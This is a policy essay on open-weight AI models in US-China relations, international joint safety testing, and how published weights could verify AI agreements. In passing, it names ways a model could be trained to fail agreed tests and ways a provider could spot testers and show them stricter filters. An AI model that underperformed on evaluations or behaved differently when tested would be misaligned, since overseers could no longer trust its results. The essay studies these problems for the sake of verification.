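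By this reasoning, Kimi K3 was easy to reveal because American companies already had better models and nothing American officials learned from the weights could make it less useful to its owner. The best American models are harder to release because few others can match them and a rival could use the weights immediately. In *Correspondence*, a reply to Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised the risk that revealed technology will spread. Like the race model of Mladenovic and colleagues, this reasoning can explain Chinese openness and American secrecy even if neither side cares about reassuring the other.

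States usually reveal strength to deter a rival or impress its allies, and a display that deters a rival may also frighten it. CAISI wrote that the release of Kimi K2 Thinking "signals growing depth" in China's AI sector. That is a conclusion about capability, and it is unlikely to reassure American officials who fear Chinese AI.

Displays can also mislead. Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck. American ships had far better technology but looked feeble by comparison because their missiles were hidden in the hull. Even specialists found it hard to judge such systems in peacetime, because they could not look inside them.

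Published weights let a rival examine a model directly, but first impressions form before that happens. On the day Kimi K3 appeared, developers in blind comparisons preferred it to every leading American model for building website front ends. Axios's *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington. A week later, the British and American institutes reported that the model was far behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

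### American reactions in 2025

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and CyberScoop reports that the release caused panic in American markets. According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, CAISI tested R1 within a week, but the results then went unused for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. So even a quick test could not reassure or warn anyone outside the government during that time.

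In April 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek. The committee called the company's website and app a direct channel for Chinese intelligence to collect Americans' private data. It also concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models unlawfully and appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee wanted tighter export controls and preparations for "strategic surprise".

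Parts of the administration wanted to go further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese AI companies.
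- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four. They were defending American businesses' access to cheap models, a position that does not require trusting China.

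OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so for once Chinese testers could examine a recent American model as thoroughly as Americans could examine R1. There is little sign that this reassured Beijing. It had little reason to, since OpenAI kept its stronger GPT-5 closed, and a company of either type in the analyst's example could publish a second-best model without giving up much. The release may still have helped Chinese scientists, who could test their methods on the models.

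The following month, CAISI reported that DeepSeek was behind American models on almost every benchmark, which gave some reassurance to American officials and anyone else who had concluded in January that China had caught up. Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance, but also as a warning. He said that DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", MeriTalk reports. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* quotes a post in which he added that letting adversaries control AI would threaten American security. CAISI was more careful, stating that it did not assert any model's general superiority and that its measurements had known limitations.

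Lutnick's reaction counts against the idea that better knowledge brings calm. He treated a weak Chinese model as a danger to its users, and other officials later treated a strong one as a danger to the country. An official who reasons in both ways will find any test result alarming. Chinese officials saw the American government use tests of open-weight Chinese models to advertise American products, which is close to the misuse of safety standards that Loke and Casper warned about.

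### Kimi K3 and the debate on bans

Relations between the US and China over AI had already worsened when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. In April the White House had accused Chinese companies of exploiting American models, though a Brookings expert quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* thought Trump might still avoid a quarrel with Xi. Some of the officials who had blocked the earlier restrictions had since left, and Axios reported four days after the launch that support for a ban was growing again.

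White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating what to do. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report, their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

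The administration settled on a narrower position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes officials defending open models while accusing Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation. Testing the weights could not settle whether Moonshot had done this. Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that crossed the line into theft.

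Much of the debate was about money. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed, pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, according to The New York Times. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about market power. A group of start-ups called a ban "a tax on intelligence" in a letter quoted in TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and argued that America would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules.

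After this outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Its August AI framework provided for voluntary government reviews of closed models and explicitly left released open models alone. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that policy on Chinese models remained unresolved. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

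The retreat from a ban is weak evidence that openness works. Accounts of the decision attribute it to industry lobbying, and industry officials also expected no harsh measures before Xi's planned visit in September. The joint British and American test came out during the debate, and its finding that Kimi K3 was far behind at cyberattacks may have helped the ban's opponents. But the institutes had tested only the hosted model, so the finding did not depend on open weights.

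Testing can also serve people who want restrictions. The former official who wrote in Just Security wants Washington to test Chinese models, publish the results, write standards based on them and then restrict models that fail. He thinks a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. He also thinks Beijing would find it harder to dismiss evidence from joint tests with allies as protectionism, and that no Chinese model would come close to passing. This is a more honest way to make policy than a sudden ban, but a Chinese company would reasonably conclude that publishing its weights had helped Washington restrict its model.

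### The House committees' report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a fuller account of what they think China intends. Their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), carries the headline claim that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. They compare open models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that an AI model would be harder to remove because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

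The committees' evidence that American companies use Chinese models is strong. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model of its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot, a fact that became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

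The evidence of dependence is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything. Both could keep using their downloaded copies if Chinese companies changed the terms for later models, so they depend on China mainly for improvements.

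The House Homeland Security Committee relies mostly on Chinese documents to show China's intent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen add that state funds help developers sustain heavy losses, and that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

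These documents are better evidence than the releases. To use the analyst's example, a company that only wanted customers would also publish cheap models, but a state academy would be less likely to recommend tying foreigners to Chinese technology if nobody in government wanted that. Still, academics recommend many things that governments do not adopt. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a less sinister process in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to wider use. A company seeking a bigger market and a state seeking influence would both welcome that.

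The chairmen also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. For example, they say the newest model from Z.ai (Zhipu) can build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. The lag has not changed much, but the chairmen are right that the abilities involved have become more dangerous. Like Lutnick and other officials before them, they see danger in both the weakness and the strength of Chinese models.

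Chinese military records also show that a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required the use of DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees warned that some of the same model families were running in large American companies. American testers can also use these findings to choose which published models to study if they want to judge Chinese military systems.

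The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, tracing which models commercial products use, and evaluating Chinese models systematically. Another is an American initiative to build open models. The chairmen want the initiative so that American companies stop using Chinese models, but if it succeeded, Chinese testers would have better American models to download and examine. Competition could thus make access more equal without either side trying to reassure the other.

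### Fears that published weights have eased

In April 2025, the House committee's most striking charge was that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' information to China. By November 2026, the two committees accepted that companies had substantially reduced this risk by running Chinese models on servers in the United States. American businesses had relied on this arrangement for months. Published weights made it possible without requiring users to trust the developer. The committees moved on to other fears, including dependence and hidden behaviour.

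Tests have also shown that some estimates of Chinese ability were too high. CAISI found that V4 Pro lagged by eight months, much longer than DeepSeek's own results implied. This should have eased the fear that China had drawn level, but no senior official seems to have cited it as a reason to relax. The finding would not ease fear about the general direction of Chinese progress, since a country eight months behind can still be catching up.

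Cooperation has grown mainly between allies. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a separate assessment from the British institute, which worked with the Americans on it. Open weights make it easy for other friendly governments to join later. American and Chinese government testers do not appear to have published a joint study of any released model, although Loke and Casper proposed in June that the two countries begin with open models.

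These reactions are imperfect evidence about trust. Officials may say something different in private from what they tell voters, companies and allies in public, and the House report has a classified annex. Almost all of the record concerns Americans responding to Chinese models, because American companies have not published a leading model for Beijing to respond to. Every large Chinese release has also come during disputes about chips, distillation and market share, so it is hard to separate officials' reactions to the release from their reactions to those disputes.

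No one knows how Washington would have reacted if the same models had been closed. Officials might have feared a closed Kimi K3 more, or paid it less attention. ByteDance's closed Doubao is not a good comparison, because American companies cannot build products on its weights and so it poses a different commercial threat.

The record weighs against the claim that publishing weights is enough to make a rival's government feel safer. It is weaker evidence against combining open weights with commitments that require greater sacrifice, which neither government has tried. The case for openness would be stronger if an official had lifted or rejected a restriction because testers examined the weights and found less danger than expected. So far, officials who have cited the tests in public have mostly used them to advertise American models or to argue for caution about Chinese ones.

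## International panels and states with little computing power

Most governments are outside the dispute between Washington and Beijing, but they still have to judge each side's claims about the other's models. A Kenyan ministry that wants to know whether Kimi K3 is dangerous can read American or Chinese reports, or it can download the weights and run its own tests. The download is free, but the tests require computers and skilled people. The best evidence of what other governments can do comes from the international network of safety institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

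### The network's joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises since November 2024. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later exercise by October 2026 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*).

| Exercise | Subject | Models | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School mathematics, reading, 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | 1 of 1 |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 2 of 2 |
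| July 2025 | Agents that might commit fraud or leak private information | Two unnamed models | 1 of 2 |
| July 2025 | Agents that solve hacking puzzles | Two unnamed models | 2 of 2 |

Open-weight models filled six of the seven places, though some of the unnamed ones may be the same model. Open-weight models suit joint testing because every member can run the same file without asking the developer. The members mainly wanted to compare their methods, so the scores are weak evidence of which models are safe.

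In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave Llama two old public exams, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024):

| Exam | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 |
| Reading comprehension (out of 100) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

The teams shared their code and logs and traced the difference in mathematics scores to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text and the limit on how much the model could write. Debugging could not remove the gap in reading scores, because the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions.

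Three friendly governments tested the same model on one exam and got scores that differed by more than nine points. That difference is large compared with the 14 to 17 points by which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on CAISI's less familiar tests. CAISI's comparison is safer because it tested both models itself. But if two rival governments each tested only their own country's model, they could easily mistake a difference in testing technique for a difference in ability.

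For the February 2025 exercise, members agreed on all the prompts for the hacking tests in advance, which sped up the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This time, Britain ran the hacking tests and Singapore ran the safeguard tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the safeguard tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The results were easier to compare, but fewer countries had checked them independently.

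Another model graded the safeguard answers, and native speakers then reviewed its grades. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the speakers disagreed with the grader on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. In the next exercise, which tested agents, members used two grading models and kept the grades off the reviewers' main worksheets. The graders still disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the language and the grader. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because judging everything an agent does is harder than judging one reply.

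The hacking tests of July 2025 were a better check, because Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office all ran the same two open models. They agreed on a common set-up, then each changed a few settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Faults in the test environment were a bigger worry. The logs contained signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions were to open a file that did not exist. The models could often have worked around these faults, but their scores may still be too low.

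Agreement became harder when two institutes built their software separately. In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak private information while doing ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 shared tasks with the same marking criteria and the same grading model. On Singapore's six tasks, one closed model finished without an error or a leak in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's set-up and 35.0% in Korea's. The other five comparisons differed by less than five points, which could be chance with about 60 runs each. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23-point gap. The institutes used all three models through APIs, even the open-weight one, so they could not be certain they were testing identical weights.

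In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its first guidance for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends always grading different models' answers in the same way, though testers may prompt each model differently when they want to know the most it can do. The guidance does not cover agents or tests of safeguards, two of the subjects that matter most for cyberattacks. The network plans to cover agents next.

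### Who runs the models

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. Kenya's work grew from reviewing answers in Kiswahili in February 2025 to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation by July. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and marked them by its own rules. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automatic graders were least reliable, and the Kenyan staff, who were best placed to notice the errors, had little control over the graders.

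Kenya and Canada may have chosen this division of labour, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain who runs the models. In a study of fetal ultrasound software, hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans and a team in Barcelona did all the analysis. The team used a single consumer graphics card, so the hospitals lacked people and authority more than hardware.

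Open weights remove one obstacle for a country in Kenya's position, because no developer or lead institute can refuse it the model. But Seah and colleagues do not name the models used in the July 2025 exercise, so a country that wanted to repeat the tests would not know which files to download.

### The hardware for the largest models

A tester can save memory by storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. For Kimi K3 that gives

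2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, holds 141 gigabytes. Smaller open models need far fewer chips:

| Model | Parameters | Chips needed at 8 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 20 | 10 |

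These are minimums for the weights alone. Ten chips hold 1.41 terabytes, so Kimi K3 would leave only about 10 gigabytes free. A running model also has to store intermediate numbers for every token in its conversation, and testers usually run many conversations at once. Such chips mostly come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, which would leave about 860 gigabytes of working memory. The pilot's organisers also list compression among the small choices that may affect a model's scores.

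The cost depends on how long the tests run. In the July 2025 hacking tests, each model tried 119 puzzles ten times and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or about 3 billion in all. If 16 chips rented for $3 each an hour and together processed 5,000 tokens a second (both figures are invented), the full set would take about a week and cost roughly $8,000. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts were nearly as informative as ten, and that the models gained little after 1 million tokens. With those limits, the tests would take about 33 hours and cost $1,600. Stronger models may make better use of long attempts, but most governments could afford sums of this size.

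A permanent testing team is harder to pay for. None of the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied had secured computing power beyond its current funding, and one depended on five separate short-term grants and credits. Adan and colleagues also cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. A team that loses its machines after each project cannot keep up with models that change every few months.

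### Cheaper ways to test

A government without chips can rent them and load the weights itself. It keeps control of the file and can do everything that open weights allow, including further training. But two countries, presumably the United States and China, hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). A neutral state would therefore often have to test Chinese models on American machines, or American models on Chinese machines. The host government might cut off its access or try to learn what it was testing.

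Buying answers from a company that already hosts the model costs even less, but it has the usual limits of hosted access, including uncertainty about which version is running. A small state could check the version by renting chips for a day to collect reference answers from the original weights, then periodically comparing the service's answers with them. The state's questions would still not be private, so the service would not suit tests on viruses or national infrastructure.

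Several states could share a testing centre. Singapore already does something similar for the network, and its tests have let Kenya bring its own concerns into an international study. But the host of a shared centre decides what to run and when. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. A centre that met those conditions would be somewhat less efficient, but its members could check one another as well as the model.

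A state could also test only smaller models, which run on a single machine. It would keep its independence but learn little about the strongest models. South Korea's institute ran different sizes of the same open models in the July 2025 exercise and found that the larger ones generally behaved more safely, with one unexplained exception. A result from a small model therefore may not hold for a larger version, and a small model's low score on a dangerous skill would be even less reassuring about the larger one.

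UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the network's July meeting in Seoul. In it, France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and going further only if they find something. This approach suits a ministry choosing a model for its hospitals, but it suits a search for hidden triggers much less well, because light tests would usually miss them. The network's own guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

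### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Many governments will never run a model and will rely on scientists to read the evidence for them. Two international efforts do this without running tests themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to record where scientists agree and disagree without taking political positions. The other is a report that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes itself as a synthesis of current evidence by more than 100 experts, who had full control over its content. Representatives of 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advised them.

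Both bodies' findings can only be as good as the tests other people publish. The safety report's estimate of how far open models lag, for example, rests on measurements made by others. When CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far V4 Pro lagged, anyone could download the model and look for the reason, and a panel could report which explanation held up. If a closed model's developer and its testers disagreed, the panel might have to report both figures. The UN panel has noted how much governments and outside researchers depend on what developers choose to share.

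The two bodies would be more useful to poorer states if they could ask for particular tests, such as having institutes on different continents repeat a disputed result on the same weights. They would not need a laboratory to make such requests, and the panel has members who know the work. Qinghua Lu, its Australian member, contributed to the network's last two exercises.

### Chinese institutions and joint testing

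China does not belong to the network, and no Chinese institution appears among the participants in the three exercises or the Singapore–Korea test. Members tested Chinese languages without it, with Australia repeating the Mandarin tests and Canada handling Cantonese. Canada's reviewers judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt meant to invite illegal copying of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Chinese reviewers would have brought different laws and probably a different idea of what counts as harmful.

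Beijing has reasons to stay out of the network even if members invited it. NIST wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China has also been building its own institutions. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the new World AI Cooperation Organization. None of the practical offers in his July speech was for joint testing. Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar, partly blames chip export controls for new divides between countries in the commentary *China's vision for global AI governance*, and wants cooperation to focus on access as well as risk. Better access to chips would also help poorer states test models, although Xiao does not make that argument.

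Chinese and American scientists sit together on the UN panel, but they review existing evidence there and do not produce it. A Chinese institute could still check the network's results without joining it. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are public, and the network posted the prompts from its February 2025 exercise on the code-sharing site GitHub. The institute could rerun the Mandarin tests on both models, have its own Mandarin speakers grade the answers, and publish any differences.

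## Which promises in an agreement released weights can check

Washington and Beijing have so far promised each other very little that anyone could check by running a model. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

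Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, and a drone choosing a single target might fall under the first but not the second.

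The United States and China do not seem close to making more detailed promises. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they or their successors want firmer commitments, they will have to ask which ones each side could check.

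### What a test result proves

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart write that governments can rely on a model evaluation only if the testers have the right model, both sides can protect their secrets, and the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

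Published weights largely meet the first two conditions. If a rule covers released models, the file on the internet is the right model to test. The developer no longer has secret weights to protect, and testers can run the model themselves without revealing their questions. Weights help less with the third condition, which Scher and Thiergart consider much harder. They describe secure testing as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, but effective testing as a long-term scientific project. For very advanced systems, they think it may be impossible to prove that testers have found everything a model can do.

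*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, but leaves the checking of promised evaluations to future work. Research on verification therefore helps more with counting chips than with evaluating models.

### Seven possible promises

| Promise | What published weights show | What private inspection adds | What monitoring of chips and data centres, or intelligence, adds | How a cheat might look |
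|---|---|---|---|---|
| No released model above an agreed capability | Many breaches, to any country that tests well | A result before release | Little | A model trained to fail the agreed tests |
| A minimum standard of safeguards | Trained-in refusals, and how easily retraining removes them | The filters around a hosted service | Little | Strict filters for testers, loose ones for favoured customers |
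| Testing before release | Whether others can reproduce the reported scores | A signed and dated record of the test | Staff who know whether the test took place | A feeble test, or a test of another version |
| Notice of new capabilities | Abilities that nobody announced, but only after release | The abilities of models the developer submits | Signs that a stronger model is in use | Silence, then a claim not to have known |
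| A cap on training compute | The model's size, but not how much text it learned from | Training records, which inspectors can partly rerun | How much computing a country has, and what it is for | A secret large model that teaches a small public one |
| Limits on unreleased models | Almost nothing | Whether the submitted models comply | Hidden data centres and unexplained chip use | A second model that nobody declares |
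| Limits on military use | Little, even if the army uses a published model | The declared systems, if the armed forces allow it | Most of the evidence | An officer who approves whatever the machine suggests |

### Rules about released models

Published weights are most useful for checking a capability limit on released models, and Loke and Casper want the two governments to start there. Writing the rule would be harder than checking it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state may be able to prove that a model scores below some figure even if no one has shown that the figure tracks the danger. For example, a model could score below a limit on biology exam questions and still give someone useful help with laboratory work.

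A rule requiring safeguards would be hard to make effective, because a little retraining removes trained-in refusals. Most developers of open models probably could not meet a rule today that required safeguards to survive retraining. Many could meet one that required only that the published model refuse dangerous requests, but it would do little about anyone willing to retrain the model. Published weights do help settle disputes over a dangerous version that turns up online, because testers can compare it with the original and learn whether somebody removed the safeguards or they were poor to begin with. Hosted services are harder to check, because a dishonest provider might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses, as Baker and colleagues note.

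A model file also does not show what its developer did before publishing it. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often change a model between the outside tests and the release. A developer could put a hash of the weights and a signed test result in a public log before release, so that anyone could check that the published file was the model tested. Scher and Thiergart also suggest secure records of a model's versions, which could show that one version differs only slightly from another.

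The two governments could use the September channel to give notice of new capabilities if they agreed what to report. Beijing would learn of many strong releases in advance from the licence filings in China's draft export catalogue, and could warn Washington. Foreign testers could compare the warnings with the published models. If they found an important ability that Beijing had never mentioned, they would know that the notice was incomplete, but not whether officials had hidden the ability or missed it. A state could also bury one important notice among hundreds of trivial ones.

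### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either of these open models would have broken the ban.

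The weights alone would not prove it, because they do not show how much text the model learned from. By the estimate of 6 × *N* × *D* operations, a model with 49 billion active parameters (*N*), like DeepSeek V4 Pro, could stay within 10²⁴ by training on

*D* = 10²⁴ / (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 trillion tokens,

about a tenth of what DeepSeek reports. Testers who found a model of that size and ability would have good reason to suspect a breach. But the developer could credit its data or its methods, and methods do improve. A careful cheat would not publish the large model at all. It would train one secretly, use its outputs to train a much smaller model, and publish that.

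Inspectors would therefore have to follow the chips. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four checks:

1. The developer really did the training or other work it declared.
2. The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
3. Known data centres are not doing undeclared work as well.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of catching it will be about 30%. Published weights help mainly with finding hidden data centres, and only for models that the developer chose to publish.

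The third check needs very accurate records of computing use. If each H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 10,000 of them reaches 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so inspectors who failed to account for 1% of its computing time over a year could miss a forbidden run. Even honest records can be off by much more than 1%. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Small groups of chips are less of a worry. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, and at the same speed 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

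Wasil and colleagues list ways to look for hidden data centres without the suspected state's permission: satellite and heat imaging, electricity use, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. They also describe how a state could evade each one, such as by pumping the heat into a large body of water or buying chips through shell companies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident of catching large violations, but that cheating states will probably be able to evade the technical methods until there is much more research. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though their value depends on how many people a cheating state needs and how loyal those people are.

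### Unreleased models and military use

Published weights are almost no help in checking a promise about unreleased models. Baker and colleagues note that tests of public AI products would also miss a disinformation operation, a cyberattack or dangerous research that uses an unreleased model. Private inspection works only for the models a state submits. For the others, Scher and Thiergart expect intelligence agencies to notice a powerful model that a country uses widely in its economy, but think two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

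The understanding on military AI that Bessent described is harder still to check, because it concerns who makes a decision. An army could run identical weights in a system that advises an officer and in one that fires by itself. Only the surrounding software and the orders would differ, and a commander could change both overnight. Foreign observers at a military exercise could see whether someone approves each strike, but they would not be there in a war. An officer with two seconds to approve each target would also satisfy the wording of the promise while exercising little judgement.

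A ban on certain military models would be somewhat easier to define. Baker and colleagues suggest limits on the use of weapons data in training, but concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. Their methods cover work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so they would miss an army adapting a published model on a few dozen chips.

### A cyber limit checked after publication

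Suppose Arvia and Belland, the two rival states from the private testing example, agree on a limit for hacking. Neither will let a company publish the weights of a model that can use 10 or more of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run any program on the target machine. In the July 2026 results, the best American models did this with 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 with none. Based on those results, the rule would have allowed Kimi K3's release and stopped American companies from publishing the weights of their best models, which they were already keeping private.

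The agreement has no inspections. Each side simply tests what the other's companies publish:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An Arvian company publishes a model. Its own tests found that the model could take over the machine through 6 flaws. |
| 3 | Belland's first test finds 7. |
| 20 | Belland retrains the model on hacking tasks, gives it better tools, and finds 13. |
| 22 | Arvia repeats Belland's procedure on the same file and finds 12. |
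| 23 | Both governments accept that the model breaks the rule, and the company takes it off its website. |

The verification went well. Both sides had the same evidence, neither had to trust the other's machines, and they agreed within days. The timetable is also realistic, since CAISI took about three weeks to report on GLM-5.2. But by day 23 thousands of people have the file, and any criminals among them have had it for as long as Belland's testers have.

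Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable" warning, where early means before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Belland's warning was reliable but could not have been early, because Belland could run its test only after the weights were published, and publishing them was the breach. A state with one missile too many can destroy it and return to the limit, but Arvia cannot take back the weights it published.

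Belland would also struggle to respond. The simplest response to a breach is to stop following the same rule, but Belland would add to the harm by publishing a dangerous model of its own. Sanctions or export controls make more sense if the Arvian government knew about the breach, which it may not have. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments responsible for reporting violations by their own companies, so that failing to report one counts against them. But the Arvian ministry might have run the same weak tests as the company and had nothing to report.

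Chance would also cause some false alarms. A model that takes over the machine through 8 flaws on average, with the same probability of success on each, would reach 10 in a single run about a quarter of the time. The two states should therefore use the average of many runs, which is easy to get when both have the file.

### Deterrence and testing before release

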